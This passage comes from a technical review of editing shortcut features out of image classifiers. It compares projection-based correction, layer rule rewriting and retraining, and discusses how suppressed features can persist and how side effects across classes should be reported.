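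Bareeva and colleagues instead apply the full projection only to some images. Their method, R-ClArC, can require that the network has predicted a class linked to the unwanted feature, that a separate linear classifier has detected the feature, or both. They tested it on photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, where plasters, pen marks and bright reflections tend to appear with particular diagnoses. One test used clean photographs, and another added a reflection to every photograph:

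| Network and photographs | No correction | Always correct | If the class is linked | If detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
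| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Correcting only some images nearly always preserved accuracy on clean photographs, but it can't help when the condition doesn't detect an affected image. VGG-16 did much better on the reflections when every image was corrected, probably because the detector missed many of the reflections Bareeva and colleagues had added.

Images that do meet the condition still get the same damaging projection. On the birds, correcting ResNet-18 only when it detected a box gave 97.6% accuracy on clean images and 97.0% on images with a box. However, the projection made this network classify every image as class 0, and every test bird with a box belonged to class 0, so the 97.0% does not show that the correction fully works. A class 1 bird next to a green box would probably be misclassified, but the test had no such bird.

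### Rewriting how a layer responds

Sometimes the aim is to make the classifier treat one thing as another, such as a snowy road as an ordinary road. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, do this by changing the weights of one layer. They take a photograph of a road and a copy in which they have replaced the road surface with snow. The layer's input for the snowy version is the "key", and its output for the original is the "value". The edit makes the layer produce the old value from the new key:

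W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the snow keys, C describes how the layer's inputs vary on other images, and Λ is the change the method learns. For any other input k, the layer's output changes by Λ(d · C⁻¹k). Overlap therefore spreads the side effects here too. If C were the identity matrix, an input with a cosine of 0.6 to the snow direction would get 60% of the change. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that other images use heavily.

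Santurkar and colleagues edited a VGG-16 using one altered photograph of a police van, and the network then made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. On 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. The average drop is small, but ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so if all three came from one class, that class's accuracy would have fallen by 6 percentage points. Santurkar and colleagues warn against this edit when a class depends on snow.

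A larger test used automatically altered objects, such as cars with wooden wheels. Editing with three example images from one class often reduced errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. The shared feature is useful here because correcting how the model handles wheels on cars also helps with scooters and trucks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples corrected many errors in the training class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

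Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, an edit could stay within this limit and still reduce accuracy on two of them to zero.

Delzer and Bender compared several newer repair methods with older ones on small datasets with strong shortcuts. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved accuracy on new images most consistently. It generates images with small changes that alter the network's prediction and adds them to the training data. It doesn't need a direction for the shortcut, but it requires more training. Most of the other methods needed labels that showed which images contained the shortcut. Grouping images by their heat maps can produce these labels automatically, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small.

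### A silent output can hide a feature

Edits that protect other classes often leave the unwanted feature inside the network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in a toy network, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, that compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then rebuilds them. They stored two features, A and B, in opposite directions and trained the network to stop outputting B.

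Removing B's direction from the compressed layer more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. If two directions are exactly opposite, removing one always removes the other. When the overlap is only partial, a skewed projection can keep A exactly, but it must amplify some other inputs by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the directions, or 2.3 times at a cosine of 0.9. Suppressing B by training only the part of the network that reads the features worked just as well and left the error on A unchanged.

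That training hid B without deleting it. Suppose B adds 0.3 to its own output before the ReLU and the bias is −0.5. The sum is −0.2 with B and −0.5 without it, so the ReLU gives zero in both cases. Raising the bias to −0.1 makes the sums 0.2 and −0.1, so B affects the output again.

Samanta and colleagues tried this on 100 networks by restoring the bias saved before suppression. AUROC for B rose from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, so the recovery was partial.

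They also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which increased the output for B too. But if A lowers the sum by 0.3, the outputs are 0.2 for B, 0.5 for an empty input and 0.8 for A, so the network responds most strongly to the wrong feature. The AUROC was only 0.159. A recovery test therefore has to include inputs without the feature, because a larger output alone may not mean the feature was recovered.

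When the compressing layer could also learn, B's direction shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Samanta and colleagues traced the shrinkage to the other 15 outputs. Training only those outputs shrank B almost as much, while the same training with B absent from the inputs left its length unchanged. In this network, B did not help predict the other features and interfered with them, so training reduced the interference. Even then, a more flexible detector found B with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced the detector's performance to chance.

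Nobody has shown the same behaviour in an image classifier. One difference is that wheels help to recognise several classes, so if someone suppressed a wheel feature only for cars, further training on trucks and buses would probably preserve the feature. Editing the final weights for cars should then count as changing how the classifier uses wheels, and later retraining could undo the edit.

### What a report of side effects needs

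An average can hide the loss of whole classes. In the skin lesion experiment, constant correction lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 to 51.5%, while the F1 score, which averages performance over the classes, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. Both figures match a network that gives every photograph the same diagnosis and is right about half of the time. A report should give the change for every class, including gains, and state the worst loss beside the mean.

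The largest accuracy loss in any one class is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an edit made 1% of ImageNet's test predictions wrong at random. The average class would have 0.5 more errors on its 50 images, but the worst of the 1,000 classes would typically have about four more, a loss of 8 percentage points. Repeating the edit with random directions shows how large a loss to expect by chance. The random edits must be the same size as the real one, as the controls in the MambaVision experiment were, and must apply under the same conditions. For example, if a detector decides which images the real edit corrects, the random edits must use it too.

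Testing also requires images that contain both concepts. For the timestamp, this means testing blond and non-blond people, each with and without a timestamp, and reporting the four groups separately. For the green box, it means including class 1 birds with a box. If the timestamp still affects the classifier's answer after the edit, removing suspected backup features along with the timestamp feature can show whether they compensate for its loss.

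The images for the final test must be separate from those used to fit the direction and choose the strength of the edit. Delzer and Bender found that validation images often included too few examples of rare combinations to choose a method's settings reliably. Researchers can create more examples by adding the unwanted feature to existing photographs, but this may also change something else. In Bareeva and colleagues' images, for example, the green box sometimes covered much of the bird's beak, so an error could come from the hidden beak instead of the box.
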